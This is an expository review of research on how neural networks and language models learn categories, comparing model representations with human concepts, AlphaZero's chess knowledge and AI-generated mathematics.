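In Saxe and colleagues' solution, the strength *a* of a pattern in the network grows at a rate proportional to *a*(*s* − *a*). A weak pattern grows very slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at *s*. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, so the network learns to tell animals from plants in about 60 percent of the time it needs to tell a canary from a salmon.

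The order depends on the network as well as the data. In a deep network, the correction to each layer depends on the weights in the other layer, so growth depends on *a*. A single-layer network trained on the same data learns all the patterns at almost the same time.

Learning in this order produces temporary mistakes. When the network has learned only what all four items share, it gives a salmon a score of one quarter for flying, the average for the four. Once it can tell animals from plants, the score rises to one half, the average for animals. It falls to zero only when the network learns to tell the salmon from the canary. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's belief that worms have bones, which nobody taught them.

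They also find a threshold below which a network does not learn a category at all. It depends on a quantity they call coherence:

C = signal × (members × shared features) / √(all items × all features)

The signal measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than elsewhere. If the signal is 1, a category of 40 items with 40 shared features among 1,000 items and 1,600 features has a coherence of 1.26, just above the threshold of 1. As in the whale example, a category needs several shared traits that go together.

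These results assume that the weights start small, that the network learns slowly and that the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. Broad distinctions come first only if the data have a suitable hierarchy. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model can "barely scratch the surface of semantic cognition". For example, people are quicker to name a robin as a bird than as an animal. The theory can allow for this if birds are very unlike other animals at the same level, but that requires data with a different structure from the simple tree.

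The theory also explains splitting better than merging. If the data stay the same, a network only adds distinctions to those it has already learned, which doesn't explain how children come to group plants with animals as living things. The children may be learning new facts about plants, such as that they reproduce and die, which would change the data.

Researchers have since tested and extended the theory. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes retraining the model on similar data. The model again learned broad distinctions before fine ones, and the influence of individual training examples changed with the stage of learning.

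Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, obtained a related result for words. They assumed that words appear together more often if they are close in WordNet, a database that records, for instance, that an owl is a kind of bird. For regular trees of words, they proved that the strongest patterns in word co-occurrence separate broad categories and weaker ones separate finer categories. They found this structure in word2vec, a simple method of representing words as lists of numbers, and in Google's language model Gemma 2B. The proof does not address the order in which a model learns these patterns.

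### Memory, order and purpose

Nava and Wyart's result shows why limited memory favours coarse categories. If a model can keep only a certain number of patterns, it does best to keep the strongest, which separate the broadest groups. In the example of four items, a network with room for only two patterns would learn to tell animals from plants, but it would treat the salmon and the canary as the same however long it trained.

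The order of the data can matter too, although it doesn't affect the description lengths in the whale example. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, taught 207 people to classify eight cartoon bugs. A single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong one for the other two. Everyone saw each bug equally often, but the exceptions came mostly late, mostly early or throughout. The researchers also trained a network on each person's exact sequence of bugs.

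| When the exceptions came | People who learned the rule and exceptions | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly late | 65% | 51% |
| Throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Mostly early | 19% | 29% |

Rubruck and colleagues argue that learners tend to settle on the simple rule and discard the other features. A network then has difficulty recovering a discarded feature, because the feature produces almost no activity and so almost no correction. Introducing exceptions gradually helps recovery. Part of this benefit may come from recency, since people who met the exceptions late had seen many of them just before the test. But in a further experiment, people whose earlier training had encouraged them to ignore features benefited more from the gradual order, as the theory predicts. A learner that has merged two groups may therefore fail to separate them later, even when its data justify it.

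Description length also treats every trait as equally important, even though some matter more than others for a learner's purposes. To correct for this, we can multiply the number of bits used to record each trait by how much a wrong guess about it would matter, though the total is then no longer the length of a real description. If each of the ten traits separating whales from fish has a weight of one-tenth and everything else stays the same, the total is 80 bits for one category and 117 for two, so the learner should not separate them. A New York oil inspector was in roughly this position, because a whale's bones made little difference to its oil. Weighting traits in this way is a numerical version of Taylor's view that a category should serve some purpose better than its rivals do.

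Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculated how data and goals jointly shape a concept. Their simplest network is linear and learns about red and blue squares and circles. Inside the network, the change from circle to square is a direction. They measure how closely the direction for red shapes matches the direction for blue ones, with a score α that is 1 when the two are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. After long training, the score is

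α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x measures how much the inputs depend on the combination of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the answers that the network has to give.

Suppose ν_x is 0.25. If the network has to report shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1, so it has a single concept of shape. If the combination matters as much as shape does, ν_y is 1 and α is one third. The network then represents the shape of red things and of blue things quite differently, even though it was trained on the same pictures in both cases. Goals make less difference in networks built from ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, where the result depends more on the inputs.

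### What should more data, more computation and different goals do?

More examples should make a learner's categories finer. Suppose ten traits each occur in 70 percent of whales and 20 percent of other water animals, independently of each other within each group. Describing 100 animals takes 844 bits with one category and 855 with two, so the learner should keep one. Describing 1,000 animals in the same proportions takes 8,163 bits with one category and 7,952 with two, so it should split them. The number of bits saved by using separate frequencies for each group grows in proportion to the number of animals, but the number needed to state each frequency grows only with the logarithm of the number of animals.

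New kinds of measurement can have a larger effect, because they add traits. They can move a whole category from one larger group to another, as dissection did with whales, or divide a category that looked uniform, as Damour's chemistry did with jade. But extra traits can also make a category harder to learn. If Saxe and colleagues' 1,000 items had 6,400 features instead of 1,600, and none of the new features were related to the category, its coherence would fall from 1.26 to 0.63 and the network would not learn it. A learner that measured far more than we do might therefore miss a small category that we notice, unless it also had more examples or a reason to focus on the relevant traits.

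More computation should change categories even when the data stay the same. Longer training lets a network learn finer distinctions, more memory lets it keep them, and a longer search may find a shorter description of the data with different category boundaries. Black similarly separated heat from temperature using results others had already published. With enough computation, a learner might not need some categories. If it could predict an animal's anatomy directly from its genome, for example, knowing that the animal was a mammal would add little.

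Different goals should lead to different categories even when learners have the same data and computing power. But goals can only select among regularities in the data, so no goal would make "round and green things" a good guide to how something tastes. Learners that also share a goal should agree more. Saxe and colleagues show that two of their networks trained on the same task will represent the same items as similar if both find the solution with the smallest weights. Networks usually come close to that solution if their weights start small, but not if they start large.

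A learner with many goals can ignore fewer traits, so its categories should be closer to those that predict well in general. Language models are a special case, because they learn to predict what people write. Nava and Wyart's main example is a tree of words in which animals divide into birds and fish. People write about animals this way, but an evolutionary biologist would put birds on a small branch among the descendants of fish.

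## Do more capable AI systems move toward human categories or away from them?

Because language models learn from human writing, a more capable one might reproduce human categories more exactly, or it might find regularities in the same text that people have missed and use those to group things. Several studies have compared models of different sizes with people. Larger models tend to group everyday objects more as people do, and to rate words more similarly on scales that researchers supply. But when researchers ask models to list whatever they associate with abstract concepts such as justice, the answers are very different from people's, and larger models are not reliably closer.

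### Measuring agreement with people

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems judge or encode the same things as similar. Psychologists often measure it by showing people three things and asking which is the odd one out. Given a whale, a tuna and a cow, someone who groups the whale with fish picks the cow, and someone who groups the whale with mammals picks the tuna. One public collection has 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 everyday objects. Researchers can use these choices to build a map that places objects close together if people treat them as similar.

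Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, made similar maps for 77 language models. They used 128 of the objects and asked each model 35,000 times which of two things was more like a third. Then they rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and calculated

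R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (total squared spread of the human map)

A perfect fit scores 1. Most triplets are too easy to reveal much about disputed categories, though. The objects include a lion, a banjo and a car, and sorting those three doesn't depend on whether whales count as fish. The 128 objects allow 341,376 triplets, so a model could classify whales differently from people and still get a high score.

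Ratings can test a particular property more directly. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five language models rate 766 Mandarin words on ten scales, including emotion, animacy and causality. But the experimenter chooses the scales, so ratings don't show which properties a person or a model would bring up unprompted. A model may also have learned from text how people answer such questions without using those properties for anything else.

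Researchers can ask for a list of a word's properties to see which ones come up unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models the instructions from two earlier studies of people, which asked for the properties, situations or associations that a word brought to mind. A short list leaves out most of what anyone knows about a word, and the answers have to be sorted into types. The researchers used another language model to sort them. When they sorted three models' answers by hand instead, the measured agreement with people changed by only 0.014 on average.

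Brain recordings don't depend on what people choose to report. Hong's team played one speaker's stories to 22 listeners while recording the magnetic fields their brains produced. The team used word ratings from people and from language models to model the speaker's brain activity, then used the result to predict the listeners' activity. The language models' ratings worked about as well as the human ones, but the patterns across brain regions and over time differed enough for a statistical classifier to tell each model from the human raters.

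### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Other research compares models with each other. If all capable learners represented the world the same way, whatever their training data, we would have some reason to expect people to share that representation. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared representation as they grow, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

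Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, re-examined the evidence, which came mainly from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, Huh and colleagues listed the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar. They did the same for its caption with a language model. The score is the average share of the ten that were on both lists. For one pair of models it is 0.135, compared with about 0.01 (10/1,023) for lists drawn at random. More capable language models had higher scores.

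The score depends on what else is in the collection. Suppose two learners must choose the nearest neighbour of a whale from a tuna, an oak and a brick. One groups animals by habitat and the other by descent, but both choose the tuna, so their agreement about the whale is 1. If we add a cow, the learner that groups by descent will switch to it, and agreement will fall to 0 although neither learner has changed.

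Koepke and colleagues found a similar effect. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the score between picture and text models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the picture and text models do differ. But when the researchers kept each list at one percent of the collection, agreement remained stable. Picture and text models therefore seem to agree about broad groups but not about which things are most alike within them.

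Their results for labelled photographs complicate this conclusion. They compared how vision models and text models ranked pairs of images by similarity, and expressed the agreement as a percentage of the agreement between vision models. Within a single class of object the figure was 77 to 85 percent, but across all the images it was only 51 to 58 percent. The models must therefore also disagree about something other than fine detail.

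Koepke's team also tested whether the trend continued in newer language models. Models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and general knowledge were less close to the vision model than the earlier trend predicted, but the trend partly continued when the team measured capability by how well a model predicts text.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that similarity can appear to rise simply because networks get bigger. Measures that compare the whole layout of two representations give higher scores to networks with more dimensions, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

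To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and set a threshold that about 95 percent of the shuffled scores fell below. The corrected score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. With invented numbers, suppose that a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.35. The corrected scores are 0.375 and 0.31, so the larger model is no longer ahead. In the real data, the correlation between a language model's capability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For lists of nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger's team concluded that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on an overall layout.

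*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that some relations across the whole layout also converge, if researchers don't require the distances to match. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argued that these results conflict because the tests differ in strictness. If two models give every pair of items the same distance, they must also rank the distances in the same order, and if they rank them in the same order, they must have the same nearest neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. On their reading, the hypothesis requires agreement on all distances, but the original evidence was only about neighbours.

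Shi and colleagues also re-examined the individual findings:

- Agreement on neighbours falls in larger collections at least partly because a list of ten covers an ever smaller region, which makes the test finer.
- Gröger's correction can remove a real trend. Its threshold follows the layers with the most chance similarity, which need not be the layers that match best. In one family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi's team compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction. However, that family had only three sizes.
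- The evidence for shared relations across the whole layout came from the links in a network that joins all the items by short steps. About 88 percent of the shared links were between nearest neighbours, so the test mostly repeated the earlier one.

They conclude that convergence on an overall layout is still an open question. Their own results are a reason for even more caution, because in another model family, preparing the data more simply reversed the trends for both overall similarity and neighbours. Picture and text models do share broad groups, but it is less certain that they share more as they grow.

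Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for individual neurons that respond alike in separately trained networks. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match would fall by about 60 percent. Matched neurons also became more selective in larger networks, responding to one recognisable kind of thing, while the others still responded to mixtures.

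The "divergent selectivity" in the title is this growing difference between matched and unmatched neurons. The results make it hard to believe that networks are becoming copies of one another as they grow. But Dravid's team did not test whether models are moving away from people, and the results don't show that most concepts differ between networks, because a network can spread a concept over many neurons.

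### Larger language models and human answers

Hong and colleagues ranked their five models by estimated size, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and treated the ranking as a rough guide to capability. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models. Agreement with human ratings rose with estimated size on eight of the ten scales, all except emotion and animacy. Much of the overall trend may come from GPT-3.5 being weak, since the other four models were all significantly closer than it was to people in how the scales related to each other.

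The brain recordings are better evidence of a gap on emotion than the lack of a trend with model size, because even the smallest model might already have been close to people. Of the ten scales, emotion had the least overlap between what the models' ratings predicted about listeners' brain activity and what the human ratings predicted. That overlap grew with model size for animacy, but not for emotion or causality. Hong's team suggest that emotion words get part of their meaning from bodily and social experience, which a model trained on text doesn't have.

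Chlapanis and colleagues found a much larger gap. In their first experiment, the models listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the properties into four types: sensory and motor experience, emotions and other internal states, social content, and verbal associations. For each type, they then tested whether a model gave many properties for the same nouns as people did. Averaged over the four types, the correlation between models and people was at most 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between two groups of people.

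A second experiment used 236 abstract words and a different set of types. The best models reached about 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people in either experiment. All the models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and internal states than people did.

Some of the gap may come from the method. The human figures compare averages over groups, so one person's list would agree less well with the rest. The nouns in the first experiment came from a German study, and the models received English translations. Companies also train chat models to give informative answers, which may favour dictionary-like associations over feelings. These factors probably don't explain the whole gap between 0.33 and 0.91, but they make it hard to say how much of it comes from a difference in concepts.

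GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from three competing companies, yet their property lists agreed much more with each other than with people's. Agreement among models therefore doesn't show that their concepts are human-like. The models may agree because they learned from similar text or had similar training.

The same 21 models did much better at rating 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion, morality or taste. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models agreed with people more closely. Chlapanis's team also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked properties such as "social". Strengthening these features made the models list more properties of that type.

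Larger models therefore seem to learn more about how people connect words with experience, but when answering freely, they don't use this knowledge as people do. Adults who know some chemistry can similarly judge whether a liquid is water by more than one standard. A model's answer may depend on whether someone asks it to apply the human standard or just assumes that it will.

### The effect of training

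In Studdiford and colleagues' odd-one-out study, larger models had maps closer to the human one, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and fit. But larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways. When the study considered these factors together, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and answer questions, was the strongest predictor of fit. Wider layers and the ability to handle longer texts also predicted a closer fit. The total number of parameters, the adjustable weights that usually define a model's size, did not improve the prediction further. Size may still matter, because widening a model's layers is one way to make it larger.

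The effect of instruction tuning also appeared with 213 emotion words. Models trained on images as well as text were somewhat less human-like once the researchers controlled for other factors, though the study included few of them.

Two further comparisons suggest that more capable systems are not always more human-like. GPT-5.4 fitted the human map less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests. FastText, a simple method similar to word2vec, did notably well despite being far smaller than any of the language models. A system can therefore learn much of the human map from patterns in word use, without being able to reason or hold a conversation.

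Agreement was better for furniture and containers than for animals and food. Most of the categories science has revised are natural ones, so the average over all 128 objects may overstate agreement about them.

Vision researchers disagree about whether size makes models more like people. Studdiford's team cite a 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, in which the training data and the training objective strongly predicted agreement with people but scale had little effect. But Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) write in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* that large models and varied data typically improve agreement. Their experiment suggests that the tasks a model learns also matter.

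Researchers left four vision networks unchanged and trained a second network on thousands of short tasks, such as working out from a few examples which pictures show small animals. The second network learned to reweight and combine the vision networks' features. For all four vision networks, the reweighted features predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the originals did. They also improved predictions of activity in higher visual areas of the brain, though those data came from only three people. Training on the same tasks usually helped less when the network didn't have to work out each task from examples.

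Reweighting changes which differences count most when the network compares two pictures, but it adds no information about them. A vision model could therefore become more human-like without extracting anything new from a picture, and a more accurate model could give most weight to differences that people ignore. An apple is a red object to someone painting it and a fruit to someone hungry, and a learner that often has to switch between such tasks may need features like ours.

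Demircan's team used no human similarity judgments in training. But they took their tasks from features of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, so human categories could have entered the training that way.

### Why do models agree with people?

There are at least three possible explanations for the agreement between AI and human categories, each with different implications for a superhuman learner. If the agreement comes from the structure of the world, a learner with very different training data should still arrive at many human categories. If it comes from human text and labels, it should last only while models learn from people. If it comes from tuning, it depends on developers continuing to reward human-like answers.

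The best evidence for the first explanation is that DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, sorts things into some of the same broad groups as language models. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people took most of the photographs on the internet and chose what to frame. Koepke and colleagues note that we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories anyway.

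FastText's result supports the second explanation, since it is trained only on text. Nava and Wyart's work on word co-occurrence shows how a hierarchy of categories could arise from text alone. But the world people write about has its own structure, so a category in a text may come from the world or from a convention for describing it.

Studdiford's results on instruction tuning support the third explanation. For a few families of models, the team could compare versions from successive stages of training. Agreement with people rose when developers trained a model on example answers and on judgments of which of two answers was preferable. It rose less when they rewarded answers that a program could check. If this pattern holds more widely, training for correctness would do less than training on preferred answers to bring models closer to human categories. But the team had few versions to compare,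 and tuning may only have taught the models to understand the question. An untuned model that handles the question badly will look less human-like whatever its concepts are.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary one influence at a time:

1. For tuning, they could compare a model's internal representations before and after it, as well as its answers. They could also tune a copy to sort animals by descent. If the copy's representations changed as much as the original's did, the human-like grouping would owe a lot to what developers reward.
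2. For text, they could train two models on the same facts about lungs, milk and fins, but have one set of texts call whales fish and the other call them mammals. Then they could ask each model which is the odd one out among a whale, a tuna and a cow. If both picked the tuna, the facts would have outweighed the label.
3. For the world, they could train a vision network on footage from cameras that nobody aimed, without captions, and compare its groups with people's. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but chess has no animals or emotions to classify.

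The effect of model size also needs a controlled test. Studdiford and colleagues call for training models that differ in one factor at a time, because comparing existing models can only reveal correlations.

The existing studies also differ a good deal in which models they tested:

| Study | Largest or newest models | Compared with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | yes |
| Studdiford and colleagues | open models of up to 42 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4 in one comparison | yes |
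| Chlapanis and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes |
| Demircan and colleagues | DINOv3 and SigLIP2 (vision models) | yes |
| Dravid and colleagues | language models of up to 30 billion parameters | no |
| Shi and colleagues | language models of up to 30 billion parameters | no |

By October 2026 even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were no longer their developers' strongest models.

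Testing newer models in the same way would not settle this question, because these tests use human answers as the standard. A model that knows little disagrees with people because it makes mistakes, so it has to agree with them more as it improves. Once it knows more than people do, it may disagree because it has found a better category, but the test would still count this as a mistake. Agreement could therefore rise for years and then fall, and a rising trend among today's models can't rule that out.

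Studies could allow for this by including questions on which laypeople and specialists disagree, and scoring each model against both groups. The laypeople should come from more than one place, since the Itzaj Maya count bats as birds and English speakers don't. A model scored only against the New Yorkers of 1818 would have lost marks for grouping the whale with the cow. Scoring it against zoologists as well could have shown researchers that it was learning anatomy.

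## What concepts do systems form where they surpass people?

Chess is a good place to look for superhuman concepts because the best programs clearly outplay people, and people have spent centuries writing down what they know about the game. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is especially useful because it learned only by playing against itself, without any human games. Any human concepts it has must therefore come from the rules of chess and its own play.

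AlphaZero has two parts. Given a position, a neural network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore how the game could continue.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network contained concepts that chess players use. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of each concept in each position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Others, such as king safety, came from Stockfish, an engine whose programmers had built in human chess knowledge. They then tried to predict each value from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, a method called a linear probe.

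The probes did badly on the untrained network, but many began to succeed after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network's estimates of who was winning also came to imply roughly the usual values for the pieces. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, studied games between successive versions. He thought AlphaZero learned what the pieces were worth before it learned to judge attacks on the king.

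A learner that had never encountered human chess therefore formed many of the concepts people use. This is better evidence that the structure of a subject can produce human categories than anything from language models, which learn from human writing. But a probe only shows that the information is in the network, not that the network uses it to choose moves.

McGrath and colleagues used a linear probe to test how well Stockfish's measure of threats, a human concept, could be predicted from AlphaZero's internal activity. The predictions improved during training and then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. AlphaZero may have outgrown the concept, or it may have kept it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The researchers also broke the network's activity into components without using human labels, and could not explain most of the components in the later layers.

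They trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. In one well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, many players now consider two of Black's replies equally good, but each network strongly preferred one of them:

| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Chance alone led these networks to prefer different moves, although they had the same rules, goal and training method. A preference for a move is not a concept, but when two options are equally good, more training won't necessarily make learners choose the same one.

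### Searching for concepts that people lack

A probe can only find concepts that someone has already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find new ones. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In the network, they represent it as a direction, *v*, in the space of possible internal activity. Their method has four steps:

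1. They collect positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagree about the best move.
2. For each position, they compare the continuation that AlphaZero prefers with ones it rejects. They look for a direction that satisfies *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ its activity in a rejected one. (The inequality is reversed if the plan is to avoid something.) Among the directions that qualify, they choose the one with the smallest total weights.
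3. They find other positions that fit the same direction and use some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had chosen the same move as the final version less than 20 percent of the time. Then they test it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.
4. They try to reconstruct the direction from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in human games. They keep the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always do better, however many they use. This eliminated 27.1 percent of the remainder.

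About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would remain. In the third step's control, students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on positions chosen for a concept.

The test of novelty is weaker. In one late layer, the network's activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5 percent. Schut and colleagues treat these numbers as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. But a direction might be more common in AlphaZero's games because AlphaZero reaches positions that people avoid, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it.

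### Four grandmasters

The team then tried to teach the concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

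| Player (anonymous) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept. The published standard error is 0.12, but if the gain on each concept is a whole number of puzzles, this breakdown gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be chance, but it is less certain than the published error implies.

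It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think top players do this anyway. It would have helped to have some grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, a control like the one for the student networks. If those grandmasters had improved just as much, we would have no reason to attribute the improvement to the particular concepts.

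One puzzle shows what a new concept might look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens the position of Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually value a queen at nine points and a bishop and knight together at six. White comes out better if the pawn is on h6, but the same sacrifice loses if it isn't.

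People already knew how to provoke a weakness, and they sometimes sacrifice queens, but combining the two for a long-term advantage seemed new. The player solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the four later ones. But the researchers describe the concept vaguely and admit that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common.

An earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes a failure involving the concept of gaining space while accepting a loss of material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one because the opponent could hold on to an extra pawn. The grandmaster knew all the relevant considerations but weighed them differently from AlphaZero.

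Some of these differences may arise because AlphaZero and people have different goals. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned against an opponent as strong as itself and was not rewarded for winning quickly. A tired human player may simplify a winning position to avoid mistakes, or complicate a drawn one in the hope that the opponent will err. People would therefore not always benefit from learning a concept that AlphaZero uses and they don't.

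### Genomes and pendulums

Some scientific models also learn mainly from measurements, not from human descriptions. In 2025, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, examined Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. They found that distances between bacterial species inside the model, measured along a curved surface, followed distances on the evolutionary tree. This suggests that a learner could arrive at Hennig's groups by predicting DNA. But the test isn't clean, because some of Evo 2's training sequences carried labels giving the organism's place in the official taxonomy.

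In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University gave a program videos of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. Physicists describe its state with four variables, two angles and two speeds of rotation. The program also found about four, but the team could match only two of them, loosely, to the angles. When they ran it again, it found the same number of variables, but they were different from the first set.

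Unfamiliar variables do not always contain new information. If *a* and *b* describe a physical system completely, then so do *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, because anyone can calculate one pair from the other. A physicist who saw only the second pair might not recognise it, but would know just as much. Two learners can therefore describe the same thing with different variables even when they have the same information.

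More varied evidence seems to reduce such differences. In 2025, Xinghong Fu, Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark trained many networks on standard physics problems and found that the networks' theories tended to converge as the training covered more kinds of physical system. But the networks sometimes still fell into groups with different theories.

### The mathematics of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. If the proofs depend on ideas new to mathematicians, those ideas would be the best example yet of superhuman concepts outside games. But the model might have succeeded by combining known ideas faster and more persistently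 than people can.

Earlier results provide some evidence for both explanations. Experts who studied a nearly 250-page paper that OpenAI released in August told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. Another OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, a colleague of the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman credits AI with "original ingenious ideas". According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, so people could learn whatever was new in it.

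Many of the October papers are harder to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer's tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. An unfamiliar concept could make a proof hard to read, but so could bad writing. To find out which, mathematicians will have to try to rewrite the proofs using only ideas they already have. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) predicts that it will take years to work out what the breakthroughs are and how the model made them.

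Some of the results may also be wrong. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families and did not release the prompts, so it is hard to tell where an idea came from, even if the proof is correct. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that people should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem from one prompt as unverified until others can repeat them.

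Lean cannot settle this, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether its ideas are new. The proof it checks may also differ from the one people read. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that its Lean code did not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Someone who read the paper to learn the idea behind the verified proof could therefore have learned a different one.

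After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter. According to Hindustan Times, they warned that using open problems to test AI models could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. Even a proof that contains a new concept could have this effect if nobody manages to extract the concept and use it elsewhere.

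### Do people need new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. They assume that the two conceptualise the world differently, even where their concepts look the same. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity indicated fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept a separate name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, to remind researchers that it probably differs from ours.

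They also think a good word picks a useful level of detail. A complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed to be useful, while a statement such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too general to predict its moves. Chess players already have words like "fork" and "pin" for patterns at a useful level, and would need more such words to discuss AlphaZero's play.

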